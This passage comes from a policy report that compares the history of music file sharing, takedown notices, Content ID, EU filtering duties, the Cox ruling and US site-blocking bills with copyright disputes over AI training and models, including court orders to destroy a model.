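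Meanwhile, people could now buy the music they had downloaded for free through Napster. Apple opened its iTunes store in 2003 and sold single songs for 99 cents, when a CD had cost about $19 in Napster's first year. In *What's Past is Prologue* (Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues, 2025), a panel discussion of file sharing and AI, Annemarie Bridy credits Apple's Steve Jobs with persuading the record companies to accept these terms. By 2009 Apple had also persuaded them to drop the software locks on the files. Spotify launched in 2008 with a subscription to a whole catalogue.

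Legal supply reduces piracy. Using rival networks' programmes as a comparison, Danaher and colleagues found that piracy of the television network NBC's programmes rose by about 11 per cent after it withdrew them from iTunes in late 2007. Luis Aguiar and Waldfogel found that Spotify displaced both piracy and sales. They estimated in 2015 that 137 streams replaced one download. At the rates of the time, those streams earned about 96 cents and a download earned 82 cents, so the industry's revenue stayed roughly the same.

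By 2020, Danaher and colleagues knew of no study in which better legal supply alone had cut piracy by more than 25 per cent, and they found that measures against users and pirate sites could win back some sales. Techdirt's *Yet Another Study Shows You Beat Piracy Through Innovation, Rather Than Enforcement* therefore goes further than the evidence supports when it concludes that enforcement has been a "huge waste of time".

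Licensing probably did need enforcement, but mainly against companies. If Napster had won, it could have attracted investors, improved its service and offered every song free while Apple charged 99 cents. The lawsuits against companies kept the free alternatives unreliable and short of money, which was enough for a convenient paid service to compete. The evidence that the suits against individuals helped is much weaker. Piracy was still widespread while they ran, and the effect in Sweden faded once people saw that they were unlikely to be caught.

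Licensed music sales began before the law was settled. iTunes opened two years before the *Grokster* ruling, and it took 11 years from Napster's launch for a court to close LimeWire, the last big service of its kind. Bill Rosenblatt, who moderated the panel, found that every other technology that disrupted recorded music took even longer.

### The levy that never came

Some scholars wanted to make file sharing legal and pay for it with a levy. Neil Netanel, in *Impose a Noncommercial Use Levy to Allow Free Peer-to-Peer File Sharing* (2003), proposed a charge averaging about 4 per cent of the retail price on products and services that file sharing made more valuable, such as internet access, computers and music players. In return, anyone could share and remix works for non-commercial purposes. William Fisher, in *Promises to Keep* (2004), proposed that owners register their songs and films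 with a government office, which would estimate how often people played each one and divide the proceeds of a tax accordingly.

Both plans improved on the 1992 levy by covering computers and distributing money according to use rather than shop sales. They would also have spared people like Thomas-Rasset from lawsuits, and let students keep the $70 benefit that Rob and Waldfogel measured while paying musicians some money for it.

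Congress adopted neither. France came closest in December 2005, when a thinly attended National Assembly voted 30 to 28 for a "global licence" that would have let internet subscribers share files for a monthly fee. The government had the provision removed a few months later.

The plans had poor political prospects from the start. Record companies and film studios would have lost the power to refuse permission or set a price, and device makers and internet providers would have had to collect the money. Households that never shared a song would have paid too. Paying by number of plays also invites fraud, since a musician can leave his own song running all night. Once iTunes was selling millions of songs, opponents could argue that the market had solved the problem and that legal free copies would destroy that market. Those sales also made the plans harder to reconcile with the three-step test.

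Private companies ended up offering something close to Fisher's plan. A Spotify subscriber pays a flat fee for as much music as she likes, and the company divides much of the money by number of plays. Unlike in Fisher's plan, both listeners and record companies can refuse to take part, and copyright owners accepted this method of payment once they could negotiate the terms.

### Whether AI is another Napster

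Bridy, senior copyright counsel at Google, where she works on the company's AI lawsuits, thinks comparing AI training to file sharing makes "a good sound bite" but a poor metaphor. She told Rosenblatt and colleagues that training is highly transformative, while file sharing did not transform the songs it distributed. She also said that generative AI creates new works, which file sharing did not, and that AI has thousands of uses, while file sharing had one narrow use.

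Her claim about transformation is her employer's position in court, and judges have not settled it. It also covers only the training, not how a company got its books. A developer that downloads novels from a shadow library gets for free what it would otherwise have to buy, and the Ninth Circuit held the same thing against Napster's users.

Many artists fear AI more than they feared Napster because it can make new works. Bobby Rosenbloum, a lawyer for digital music services, told the same panel that earlier technologies threatened the way content reached people, while generative AI threatens the content itself. On a streaming service, for example, AI tracks can reduce musicians' income even if nobody copies a song. If a service divides $1,000 among 1,000 plays, all of songs by human musicians, and AI tracks then take over 200 of those plays, the musicians' share falls to $800, although subscribers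 pay the same as before. In the CD era, a new record reduced other musicians' income only if someone bought it instead of theirs.

Record companies can demand contracts that leave AI tracks out of the division. Gary Greenstein, another lawyer on the panel, doubts that this will be simple, because the parties would have to agree on how much use of AI makes a track an AI track, and the companies' own artists use these tools. The studies of file sharing offer little guidance on the size of this loss, because they measured sales lost to copies of the same songs, and AI tracks are different songs that compete with the originals.

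Samuelson distinguishes training from photocopying, home taping and file sharing, which all gave people copies to read or listen to, and those copies could replace purchases. In training, a machine analyses the text and nobody reads the copy. This is a good reason to treat training more leniently than Napster, but it doesn't apply when a model reproduces a chapter in its output, because a reader can use that chapter just like a shared file.

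Others expect AI to follow music towards licensing. Lyons (2024), in *Generative AI's Napster Moment*, thinks the lawsuits may end in payments to owners, as file sharing gave way to licensed streaming. Vázquez hopes for the same but sees an obstacle in that training makes individual works invisible, whereas every song on Napster still had a name and every play on Spotify can earn a payment. Developers have told Rosenbloum that they can't identify which songs went into a given output, so the money would have to be divided by a cruder measure, such as market share or the number of works supplied.

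Every recorded song involves two copyrights, one in the recording and one in the composition, and Rosenbloum says that record companies and music publishers have never agreed how to split the money between them. Downloads and streaming could go ahead partly because American law already offered a statutory licence for compositions, so iTunes is weaker evidence for purely voluntary deals than it seems. AI companies have no such licence for training.

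Licensing could also favour the largest AI developers and the largest copyright owners. Lyons warns that the cost may keep new AI developers out. Greenstein suggests that this happened in streaming, where record companies often demanded large guaranteed payments in advance and a handful of very big services now dominate. He also describes a common contract term that protects established owners by guaranteeing them a minimum share of royalties. A company with 30 per cent of the market might secure at least 27 per cent of the royalties for years, even if its market share later falls to 15 per cent. A similar clause in an AI licence would leave less for newer and smaller authors.

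The experience with enforcement applies better to AI. Lawsuits were more effective against companies than against listeners. Statutory damages are set per work, so an AI company that infringed the copyright in a million registered books would face at least $750 million. If courts find such copying unlawful, AI companies have good reason to pay for a licence even when a free copy is just as convenient.

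Rules about output face a problem similar to the one Grokster posed, because a company that publishes its model's weights can't filter the answers users get from their own copies. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can filter its answers, much as Napster could police its index. The Congressional Research Service expects the Cox ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for infringement by their users. If legislators put duties only on whoever operates a model, developers who want to avoid those duties have a reason to let someone else operate it.

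Waldfogel's finding about new music is the least safe to apply to AI. Musicians kept recording after Napster partly because their costs had fallen, and AI may well lower costs again. But listeners who are content with generated music may not need new human recordings, whereas people who shared files still wanted songs that human musicians had to record first.

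## Notice and takedown, Content ID and the duties of platforms

Congress passed the main American law on online copying, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), in 1998, a year before Napster appeared. The act banned breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, which pleased record companies and film studios. It also gave internet companies a safe harbour, which protected them from liability for their users' infringement if they met certain conditions.

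The ban on breaking digital locks covers measures such as the encryption on a film disc or an e-book, and it also forbids the sale of tools for breaking them. Some courts apply the ban even when no infringement follows. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, and since 2021 an exemption has let university researchers break the locks on films and e-books for text and data mining. The ban does little once somebody has stripped the lock from a film, because everyone else can copy the unlocked file without breaking a lock.

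The safe harbour settled a dispute over whether internet companies should be liable for copyright infringement in users' material in the same way as publishers. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) recounts that copyright owners wanted this liability, while the companies replied that a magazine editor can read every page before printing it but nobody can do that for millions of posts. Under the compromise, which the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls a "grand bargain", a host does not have to look for infringement. It must remove material promptly when a copyright owner complains, and it must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances".

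### From complaint to counter-notice

Suppose a novelist finds a chapter of her book on a stranger's blog. She sends a notice to the company that hosts the blog, naming the book and the page where the chapter appears. If she finds several of her books on the site, the statute lets her provide a "representative list" of them, according to the Copyright Alliance (2020), an industry group. She must also state that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. She risks a perjury charge only if she lies about her authority to act for the copyright owner.

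The host takes the chapter down and tells the blogger, without having to decide who is right. If it refused, it would lose the safe harbour and the novelist could sue it, though it would not automatically be liable. Statutory damages are high enough that few companies would take that risk for one blog post.

If the blogger thinks the chapter was a fair quotation in a long review, he can send a counter-notice. In it, he swears under penalty of perjury that he believes the removal was a mistake, gives his name and address, and accepts the authority of a federal court. The host passes the counter-notice to the novelist and, unless she sues, must restore the post after 10 to 14 business days.

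So even a reviewer who is in the right has his review offline for about two weeks, which may be most of its useful life. He can claim damages for a false notice, but only if the sender knowingly misrepresented the facts. Urban and colleagues recommend ending the waiting period, making senders swear that the complaint itself is accurate, and making it easier to recover damages for false notices.

The procedure can also frustrate the novelist, because if another blogger posts the same chapter the next day, she has to find it and send a new notice.

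### Five billion requests

Copyright owners responded by automating the search. Around 2010, Google's search engine processed 250,000 takedown requests in a year. In 2025 it processed more than five billion, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, and most of the recent surge came from one reporting company, Link-Busters. Many of the reported pages had never been in Google's index, so there was nothing to remove.

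Urban and colleagues did the best-known study of how accurate takedown requests are. With a team of law students, they checked by hand a random sample of the more than 108 million requests that Lumen, a public archive, received over six months. Most of these requests concerned Google's web search, and all those in the sample appeared to be automated. In one request in 25, the targeted material was not the work the sender named. At that rate, the full set would contain about 4.5 million mistaken requests.

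Journalists preferred a larger figure, that nearly 30 per cent of the requests were questionable. This is not an error rate, because it includes the 15 per cent of requests that may not have identified the work or the copy clearly enough, some of which were probably justified. It also includes the one request in 14 that raised a possible fair use defence, which a court might have rejected. Some requests did not concern copyright or were aimed at websites that had already closed.

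People also made many mistakes without software. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, about 70 per cent raised serious doubts. One person had sent more than half of the requests in the sample, but without hers the share was still 36.8 per cent, according to a summary of *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. These mistakes may matter more than the automated ones, because the image requests often targeted blogs, social media and personal websites, while more than two-thirds of the web search requests concerned sites for finding pirated files.

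Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objected that the study's findings could not be generalised to all takedown notices, since its samples consisted mainly of requests to Google. This is a fair correction to the headlines, and it means that the 4 per cent figure should not be applied to notices sent to an ordinary blog host, but it does not account for the mismatched requests. Google helped to pay for the research, though Urban and colleagues say that it neither directed the work nor saw the results before publication.

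The samples contained no counter-notices, but their absence does not show that the removals were justified. The operator of a pirate site has no reason to supply an address for a lawsuit, and the owner of an innocent page may never learn why it dropped out of the search results. In interviews, online services described the counter-notice procedure as impractical and little used.

The interviews also showed that most services still received few notices and had staff read them. A minority received so many notices, sent by other companies' software, that they processed them automatically. Some services went further than the law required by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material directly. Smaller services feared that courts or legislators would come to expect these measures of everyone, including services that could not afford them. Copyright owners complained that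 foreign pirate sites ignored their notices, a grievance that had already led to the website-blocking bills of 2011.

### A fingerprint for every song

In 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over clips that users had uploaded. An appeals court held in 2012 that a host loses the safe harbour only if it knows about specific infringing items or deliberately avoids finding out about them. The companies settled in 2014. By then YouTube had long gone further than most platforms by running Content ID, a system that finds copies without waiting for a notice.

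A record company gives YouTube a reference file, such as the original recording of a song. YouTube turns the file into a digital fingerprint, a compact description that software can compare with each new upload. If the song plays in the background of a wedding video, the system makes a claim and follows the instruction the company left in advance. It can block the video, leave it up and pay the company the advertising revenue, or just report how many people watch it.

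The uploader can dispute the claim. The claimant then has 30 days to respond, or the claim expires. If the claimant rejects the dispute, the uploader can appeal. If neither side gives way, YouTube puts the video back and the claimant has to go to court. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the figures from YouTube's latest report:

| Stage | 2025 |
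|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42% |
| Later appeals that uploaders won | 75% |
| Claims left for the owner to take to court | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits | Fewer than 1% of those |

The small share of Content ID claims that are disputed and the high share of disputes that succeed don't measure how often the system is wrong. An uploader who loses a few cents of advertising revenue has little reason to dispute a claim, and one who depends on YouTube for a living may be afraid to. On the other hand, many claims that failed were never examined, because the claimant didn't reply in time. Even so, uploaders had to dispute more than eight million claims in one year to get them removed.

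For Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert's *Out of Tune?*, outside researchers uploaded several thousand videos in private mode and recorded how Content ID treated them. They judged the matching technology to be advanced and traced the system's problems to the institutional arrangements around it. This is plausible, since even a perfect match shows only that a song is in the video, not whether the claimant owns the song or whether the video is a parody.

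Copyright owners usually use Content ID to earn money from copies rather than remove them. In 2025 they did so with more than 90 per cent of their claims. By December 2024 YouTube had paid them over $12 billion in advertising revenue through the system, up from the $9 billion it had reported by December 2022. The increase is roughly $1.5 billion a year, for copying that nobody had licensed in advance. The American levy of 1992 never raised nearly as much, and it did not track actual copying. Content ID identifies the recording, and YouTube can count how often people watched the video.

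Content ID revenue goes only to copyright owners whom YouTube admits to the system. In 2025, 7,626 owners had access, and the 4,454 who used it made 99.48 per cent of all copyright claims and removal requests on the site. Another 295,531 owners used a web form, which gets a video removed but earns them nothing. YouTube has a serious reason to restrict access, because a fraudster with a false reference file could collect revenue from thousands of other people's videos. Its staff judged that more than 6 per cent of removal requests through the web form in 2025 probably came from people who didn't own the work. But YouTube also decides whom to trust, and independent musicians have no legal right to access.

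### Europe's duty to filter

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive made part of this compulsory. Under it, a platform that stores and promotes large amounts of users' uploads for profit is itself communicating those works to the public, so it needs a licence and is directly liable without one. The rule excludes non-profit encyclopedias, scientific repositories, online marketplaces and private cloud storage.

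Copyright owners may refuse to license their works, so a platform can't always get permission. It can then escape liability only by showing that it did all of the following:

- It made its best efforts to get a licence.
- It made its best efforts to keep specific works off the site, once their owners had supplied the necessary information.
- It removed works promptly on notice, and made its best efforts to stop people from uploading them again.

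Platforms less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million have lighter duties. They must seek licences and act on notices, but they have to prevent repeat uploads only if they average more than five million visitors a month.

Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the article, arguing that it would force platforms to screen everything before publication. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the court agreed with much of this argument. It found that large platforms could not screen uploads without automatic filters, and at the hearing neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative. The court also found that filtering before publication restricts freedom of expression, and it held the EU legislature responsible for that restriction.

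The court upheld the article anyway, because the directive includes safeguards on filtering. Platforms may not use a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads. Users in every member state must be able to quote, criticise, review, caricature, parody and imitate existing works, and platforms must tell them so. Owners must first supply information about the works they want kept off the site. If a platform blocks an upload, the user can complain, and a human must review the complaint without undue delay. After that, the user must be able to turn to an out-of-court body and the courts.

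Two further points in the judgment limit filtering more than the rest. Platforms need only make their "best efforts" to keep infringing works off the site, but they must ensure that lawful uploads stay available. The law also cannot require a platform to block an upload if it would need to make an independent legal assessment to know that the upload was unlawful. Together, these points seem to limit automatic blocking to fairly obvious copies, such as a whole film, and to leave a doubtful clip online until someone has looked at it.

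The court did not explain how software should recognise a parody, and it left much of the detail to national legislatures. Germany's law presumes that some short extracts are lawful, including up to 15 seconds of a film or song, if the user combines them with other material and makes little or no money from them. This limit is crude, since a longer clip may be fair criticism and a shorter one may not, but software can apply it.

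### Cox and the provider's intent

While Europe was adding duties, the U.S. Supreme Court removed a reason to perform existing ones, in a case involving Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Cox sells the internet connections people use to share songs but doesn't host the songs itself. Over about two years, a company working for Sony and other music owners sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address that someone had used to share music.

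According to the opinion, published on FindLaw, Cox warned a subscriber after the second infringement notice, suspended the connection after further notices, and considered closing the account after 13. Cox said this system stopped 98 per cent of the infringement it identified. Sony pointed out that Cox had closed only 32 accounts for infringement in the period, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills.

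Cox could not use the safe harbour because a court had ruled in an earlier case that it did not qualify in those years. An appeals court rejected part of the jury's $1 billion verdict because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement, but it held that supplying a connection to known infringers was enough for contributory liability.

The Supreme Court heard the case in December 2025 and reversed that ruling in March 2026. All nine justices sided with Cox, but for different reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, not if it merely knew about infringement and did too little to stop it. To prove intent, a copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged infringement, as Grokster had, or that the service has no substantial lawful use.

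Sony argued that this made the safe harbour pointless, since no provider needs protection from a liability that doesn't exist. Thomas replied that the 1998 Act created defences but no new liability. The Act also states that a company's failure to qualify for the safe harbour must not count against its other defences.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with Sony that providers could now serve every known infringer "without lifting a finger". Cox's own lawyer had conceded that the safe harbour would do nothing for providers in future. She would have kept open the possibility of liability for knowingly helping an infringer. Cox would still have won under her test, because a notice identified only a connection. The infringer might be anyone in a household, a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, or one of thousands of customers of a smaller provider that bought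 its connection from Cox.

Sotomayor's reading of the incentives is more convincing. Congress offered providers protection from liability in return for action against repeat infringers, and a provider that faces no liability has little reason to take such action. But under the older rule, a family could lose its internet connection, and perhaps a parent's job with it, because of a teenager's downloads.

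The consequences for hosts such as YouTube are less clear. Thomas wrote about any "provider of a service", so a host that ignores a notice about a particular video may now have a defence to a contributory claim. It would still risk vicarious liability, as a new Napster would. A large host in Europe can't make the same argument about intent, because Article 17 treats the host itself as communicating the work.

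### Sending a notice about a model

A takedown notice works well enough on a training dataset hosted at a known address. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got a website to remove Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers had used to train language models. Other copies survived, and the removal had no effect on models that companies had already trained.

A novelist who wanted her chapter removed from such a model would have nothing comparable to point to, because the weights contain no separate file of it to delete. The company could instead filter the model's answers, but it would need her text to compare them against, just as Content ID needs a reference file.

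She also needs somebody who can act on her complaint. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can, but it probably can't claim the safe harbour for hosts, because that covers material stored by users and the chatbot's answer isn't a user's upload. If the company has published the model's weights, a notice can get them removed from the download page but can't remove the copies people already have.

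Mistaken copyright blocks would be harder to notice in a chatbot than on YouTube. YouTube tells uploaders when Content ID has claimed a video, and they can dispute the claim. A student whose chatbot refuses to quote a paragraph for an essay may not know whether copyright was the reason, and neither the 1998 Act nor Article 17 gives her a way to complain.

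## SOPA and PIPA: the defeat of website blocking in the United States

Takedown notices had little effect on pirate sites whose operators lived abroad and ignored them. Lawsuits were not much use either, because these operators were beyond the reach of American courts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting* explains. But Americans found the sites through American search engines, reached them through American internet providers and often paid through American card companies. Two bills introduced in 2011 would have made those companies cut the sites off.

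Senator Patrick Leahy introduced the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in May. Representative Lamar Smith introduced a broader bill, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), in the House in October.

### Four kinds of order and a private notice

Under U.S. Congress' *Stop Online Piracy Act* (2011), the Attorney General could go to court over a foreign site that served Americans and committed or facilitated criminal infringement. If the government couldn't find the operator, or he had no American address, it could sue the site itself, so a case could go ahead with nobody to defend it. Once the court granted an order, four kinds of company normally had five days to act:

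- Internet providers had to take reasonable measures to stop American subscribers from reaching the site.
- Search engines had to stop linking to it.
- Payment networks had to stop processing American customers' payments to it.
- Advertising services had to stop placing advertisements on it or for it, and stop paying it.

The measures for internet providers included blocking through the domain name system (DNS). When someone types a site's name, a DNS server, usually run by their internet provider, looks up the numerical address that their computer needs. Under a blocking order, the provider's server would not supply that address. The site would stay online, and anyone who used a different DNS server could still reach it. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction against people who knowingly offered tools for getting round the blocks.

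Under SOPA's private route, a copyright or trademark owner could act without first going to court. The owner could send a payment network or advertising service a notice alleging that a site was "dedicated to theft of U.S. property", and the company had five days to stop doing business with the site, whether it was American or foreign. The site's operator could answer with a sworn counter-notice, and the owner could then sue. The procedure resembled the takedown system of 1998, except that a notice could end a whole site's income instead of removing a single page.

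PIPA allowed similar government orders but had no such notice, so an owner who wanted to cut off a site's payments had to persuade a judge first.

The bills that protesters defeated in January 2012 were considerably weaker than the ones they had been warned about, because the sponsors had already given up several powers. Leahy's bill left out the government domain seizures proposed in a 2010 forerunner (TheDomains, *Government Domain Seizures Are Out of PROTECT IP Bill*, 2011). In December 2011 Smith offered an amendment that dropped the private notices and limited SOPA to foreign sites. The text in TheDomains' *House Markup Hearing on SOPA Underway Won't End Today* (2011) also ruled out orders that would impair the security of the domain name system. In mid-January 2012, a few days before the defeat, both sponsors retreated from DNS blocking altogether.

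### For and against

Supporters pointed first to lost sales. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) cites research that found home video sales fell by 27 per cent in the four years after the file-sharing system BitTorrent appeared. Supporters of blocking today also use a US Chamber of Commerce estimate, repeated in The Capitol Forum's *America Is the Last Holdout on Site Blocking*, that video piracy costs the American economy at least $29.2 billion a year. Such totals deserve caution, because lost sales are hard to count and people who save money on films usually spend it on something else.

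The argument about enforcement was stronger. Record companies could close Napster because it was an American company with an office and a bank account. If they sued a foreign operator, they might win a judgment and collect nothing. The companies that carried the operator's traffic and handled its payments had done nothing wrong, but they were the only ones an American judge could effectively order to act.

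Critics thought DNS blocking would make the internet less safe. Users who wanted a blocked site could switch to DNS servers abroad, whose operators might send them to a fake bank website. *Letter to Chairman Leahy and Ranking Member Grassley*, published by Human Rights Watch (2011), warned the senators of identity theft and questioned whether blocking would reduce piracy enough to justify the risk. It also warned that undemocratic governments could cite the American law as a precedent for censorship. Network engineers were introducing a security standard that let computers check whether a DNS answer was genuine, and they objected that a computer could not easily tell a court-ordered block from an attack.

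Blocking could also affect lawful speech. SOPA would have let a court act against a "portion" of a site, but DNS blocking works on a whole domain name. If one page among thousands held pirated films, an internet provider using this method could not block that page without blocking the rest.

The definitions were loose too, especially for the private notices. A site could qualify if its operator took "deliberate actions to avoid confirming a high probability" of infringement. Under the safe harbour, a video host did not have to search its users' uploads, and an aggressive copyright owner could have described that as deliberate avoidance. *The Stop Online Piracy Act*, an analysis by the digital rights group CDT, warned of major new litigation risks for such hosts. A clause in SOPA left existing copyright liability unchanged, but a host could still lose its card payments without being liable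 to anyone.

The process favoured whoever complained. A payment company had little reason to defend a small customer, and NetCoalition (2011), which represented internet companies, pointed out that the bill gave companies immunity for cutting off sites voluntarily. A counter-notice lifted a payment company's duty to stop payments but did not oblige it to resume them.

The critics were right about DNS blocking and the private notices. They had a much weaker case against cutting off payments and advertising by court order, which did not alter the network and required a judge to look at the evidence first. But the bills combined these tools, and the public debated them as a package.

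### The protest of 18 January 2012

On 18 January 2012 the English Wikipedia replaced its articles with a black page for 24 hours. Reddit closed for half a day, and Google covered its logo and asked American visitors to sign a petition. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that 162 million people saw the black page and that more than eight million used it to look up their representatives. Google counted more than seven million signatures. These are the organisers' own figures. The eight million are a better measure of the pressure on Congress than the 162 million, most of whom had presumably come to read an article.

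Members of Congress changed sides within hours. The news organisation ProPublica counted 80 members in favour of the bills and 31 against before the protest, and 65 in favour and 101 against the day after. Some senators probably also withdrew as cosponsors of PIPA, since ProPublica's *S.968* lists 41 cosponsors and *Bill Summary & Status*, a congressional record from after the bill stalled, lists 31. On 20 January the Senate's leaders postponed their vote and Smith shelved SOPA. Neither bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

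On 19 January, the day after the protest, American prosecutors shut down Megaupload, a huge file-storage site run from abroad. They did not need SOPA, because the company rented servers in Virginia and used a .com address. According to research that Danaher and colleagues review, the shutdown raised digital revenues from Hollywood films by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent. Existing law could evidently reach some foreign pirates, though not those who kept their servers and domain names out of the United States.

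### What blocking did in Britain

British courts began ordering blocks while Congress was still debating them. In October 2011 the High Court ordered internet providers to block Newzbin2, an index of pirated files, and by April 2015 more than 125 sites were subject to such orders. Danaher and colleagues used three rounds of blocking to test whether people then paid for films and television. The blocks applied to everyone in the country, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so the researchers compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all.

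The first round, in May 2012, covered only The Pirate Bay, the country's most popular piracy site. The block cut the heaviest users' visits to the site from about 231 a month to about 12. But their visits to other sites of the same type rose from 80 to 103 a month, and they used virtual private networks (VPNs) more. These services hide a user's location and so get round a national block. Visits to legal sites did not increase. A Dutch study of a block on the same site also found no lasting fall in piracy.

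Blocking many sites at once had a different effect. In November 2014 providers blocked another 53 sites, and the researchers followed 24,620 internet users for three months before and after. Visits to the blocked sites fell by 88 per cent. People who had used those sites also visited other piracy sites less, and the blocks increased their use of paid streaming services by 7 to 12 per cent. New paid subscriptions also increased. A round of 19 blocks in 2013 had produced similar results.

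The researchers attribute this to piracy having become inconvenient. When one site disappears, most of its users already know another, but when all the familiar sites disappear, a user has to find a new one, learn how it works and risk infecting her computer, so Netflix starts to seem easier.

This is good evidence that blocking can move some people to legal services, at least for a few months. However, the study measured visits rather than money, and it did not count lawful sites that the blocks might have caught. In October 2024, Italy's rapid blocking system, built mainly to stop pirated football broadcasts, disrupted Google Drive for several hours. Blocking seems to work only with a long and frequently updated list, and such a list also creates the most opportunities for mistakes.

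### The bills of 2025 and 2026

According to The Capitol Forum, nearly 60 countries have some form of site blocking. The idea returned to Congress in January 2025, when Representative Zoe Lofgren, a leading opponent of SOPA, introduced the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act. Senators then drafted their own version, Block BEARD. In September 2026 the House and Senate groups merged their proposals into the DEFEND IP Act. Less than two weeks earlier, Representative Darrell Issa, who had also opposed SOPA, had introduced a rival bill, the American Copyright Protection Act (ACPA).

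Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026) attributes the failure of earlier efforts to a lack of due process, threats to free speech and overly broad powers, which were largely the objections critics raised at the time. Two of the senators it names, Marsha Blackburn and Adam Schiff, were original cosponsors of SOPA in the House.

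Both new bills require two decisions by a judge. Van der Sar describes the DEFEND IP process in *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers*. A copyright owner first asks a federal court to designate a foreign site as a piracy site, and the operator has 20 days to respond. The owner then asks for a blocking order, and the judge must consider whether blocking is feasible and effective and whether a less burdensome measure would work. An order lasts a year and can be renewed, and providers choose their own blocking method.

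The bills differ mainly in who must block and what happens after a mistake, as Van der Sar, in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*, sets out:

| | ACPA | DEFEND IP |
|---|---|---|
| Internet providers covered | At least 100,000 monthly users | At least 50,000 subscribers |
| DNS services covered | At least 100,000 monthly users | Public services with revenue above $100 million |
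| VPNs | Covered, with the same threshold | Excluded if the company offers nothing else |
| Lawful use that still permits blocking | "Only limited" commercial significance | No commercial significance |
| Compensation for wrongful blocking | Up to $250,000, if the copyright owner was at fault | None |

A site can also qualify under either bill if its operator designed it primarily for infringement or markets it for that purpose.

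These are improvements on SOPA, but critics still object to DNS blocking. The campaign group Public Knowledge argues that an order against a DNS service with users worldwide would block the site for all of them. Mullin (2026) of EFF objects in *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs* that blocking undermines basic internet infrastructure. ACPA deals with mistakes better, because its compensation gives copyright owners a reason to check their lists, while DEFEND IP has the better definition of a pirate site.

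The Cox ruling has made blocking orders more valuable to copyright owners because they can now rarely hold an internet provider liable for its subscribers' piracy. But both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027. Issa is retiring, and Senator Thom Tillis, who leads DEFEND IP in the Senate, did not seek re-election.

### Ordering a company to destroy a model

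American courts can already order the destruction of infringing copies, a remedy that could do more collateral damage than blocking a website if applied to an AI model. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) describes two ways it could apply. If the weights count as a copy of a novel, the model is itself an infringing copy. Even if they don't, courts can also order the destruction of moulds, master tapes, film negatives and other articles "by means of which" someone may make copies. The legal scholar Elizabeth Joh has pointed out that a model capable of producing infringing passages might be such an article.

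American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to treat a model as a copy only of works that are easy to extract from it. That would limit the first route to a few copyright owners, but would not necessarily limit the second.

Outside copyright, the Federal Trade Commission ordered something similar in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Those models had one narrow purpose, whereas a general chatbot may help millions of people write code or translate letters.

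The comparison between such an order and SOPA is this report's own. The objection about lawful use is stronger here. Wrongly blocking a domain also blocks its neighbours' lawful pages, but an order to destroy a chatbot would end every lawful use of it, even if the infringement concerned only a few hundred books. Under DEFEND IP, a site with a significant lawful purpose is generally safe unless its operator built or marketed it for piracy. According to Lee and colleagues, the destruction remedy has no equivalent limit because courts have not confined it to articles that people used to infringe.

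It is difficult to compromise by removing only the infringing material from a model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of Mickey Mouse. To stop a model from drawing him, a developer might have to remove other cartoon mice, whose copyright nobody has infringed. Even then, the model might still produce something too close to Mickey from what remained.

The doubts about effectiveness apply mostly to models with published weights, which would remain available despite the order, much as The Pirate Bay survived abroad. A company that keeps its weights private can comply, but its users might move to a rival trained on the same books, as pirates moved in 2012. An order against one developer might therefore do little for the novelist.

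The objections about network security and absent defendants mostly don't apply to destroying a model, which doesn't interfere with DNS servers, and an AI company can afford excellent lawyers. But the businesses and individuals who depend on the model, like the owners of lawful pages on a blocked domain, would not be parties to the case.

A mistaken destruction order is also much harder to reverse than a mistaken block. An internet provider can restore a site in minutes, while a company might need months and a great deal of money to retrain a model. Lee and colleagues observe that if the model is an infringing copy, destroying it adds little to a permanent injunction except that it cannot be undone. Destruction would also give copyright owners more bargaining power, because the owner of a single book could demand a price based on the cost of replacing the whole model rather than the value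 of her book.

*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes that courts order a model's destruction only in exceptional cases, such as wilful and continued infringement. A court would first try to disable only the affected parts of the model, where its design allows that, or order a continuing royalty if a permanent injunction would be disproportionate. This is sensible, though a royalty lets a developer copy first and pay later. A court could reduce that advantage by setting the royalty above the normal licence fee and giving the developer a deadline to replace the model with one trained on lawfully acquired books.

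## Google Books: copying everything and showing little

People who taped a film or downloaded a song wanted to watch or hear it. Google copied more than 20 million library books but let the public read only small fragments of those still in copyright.

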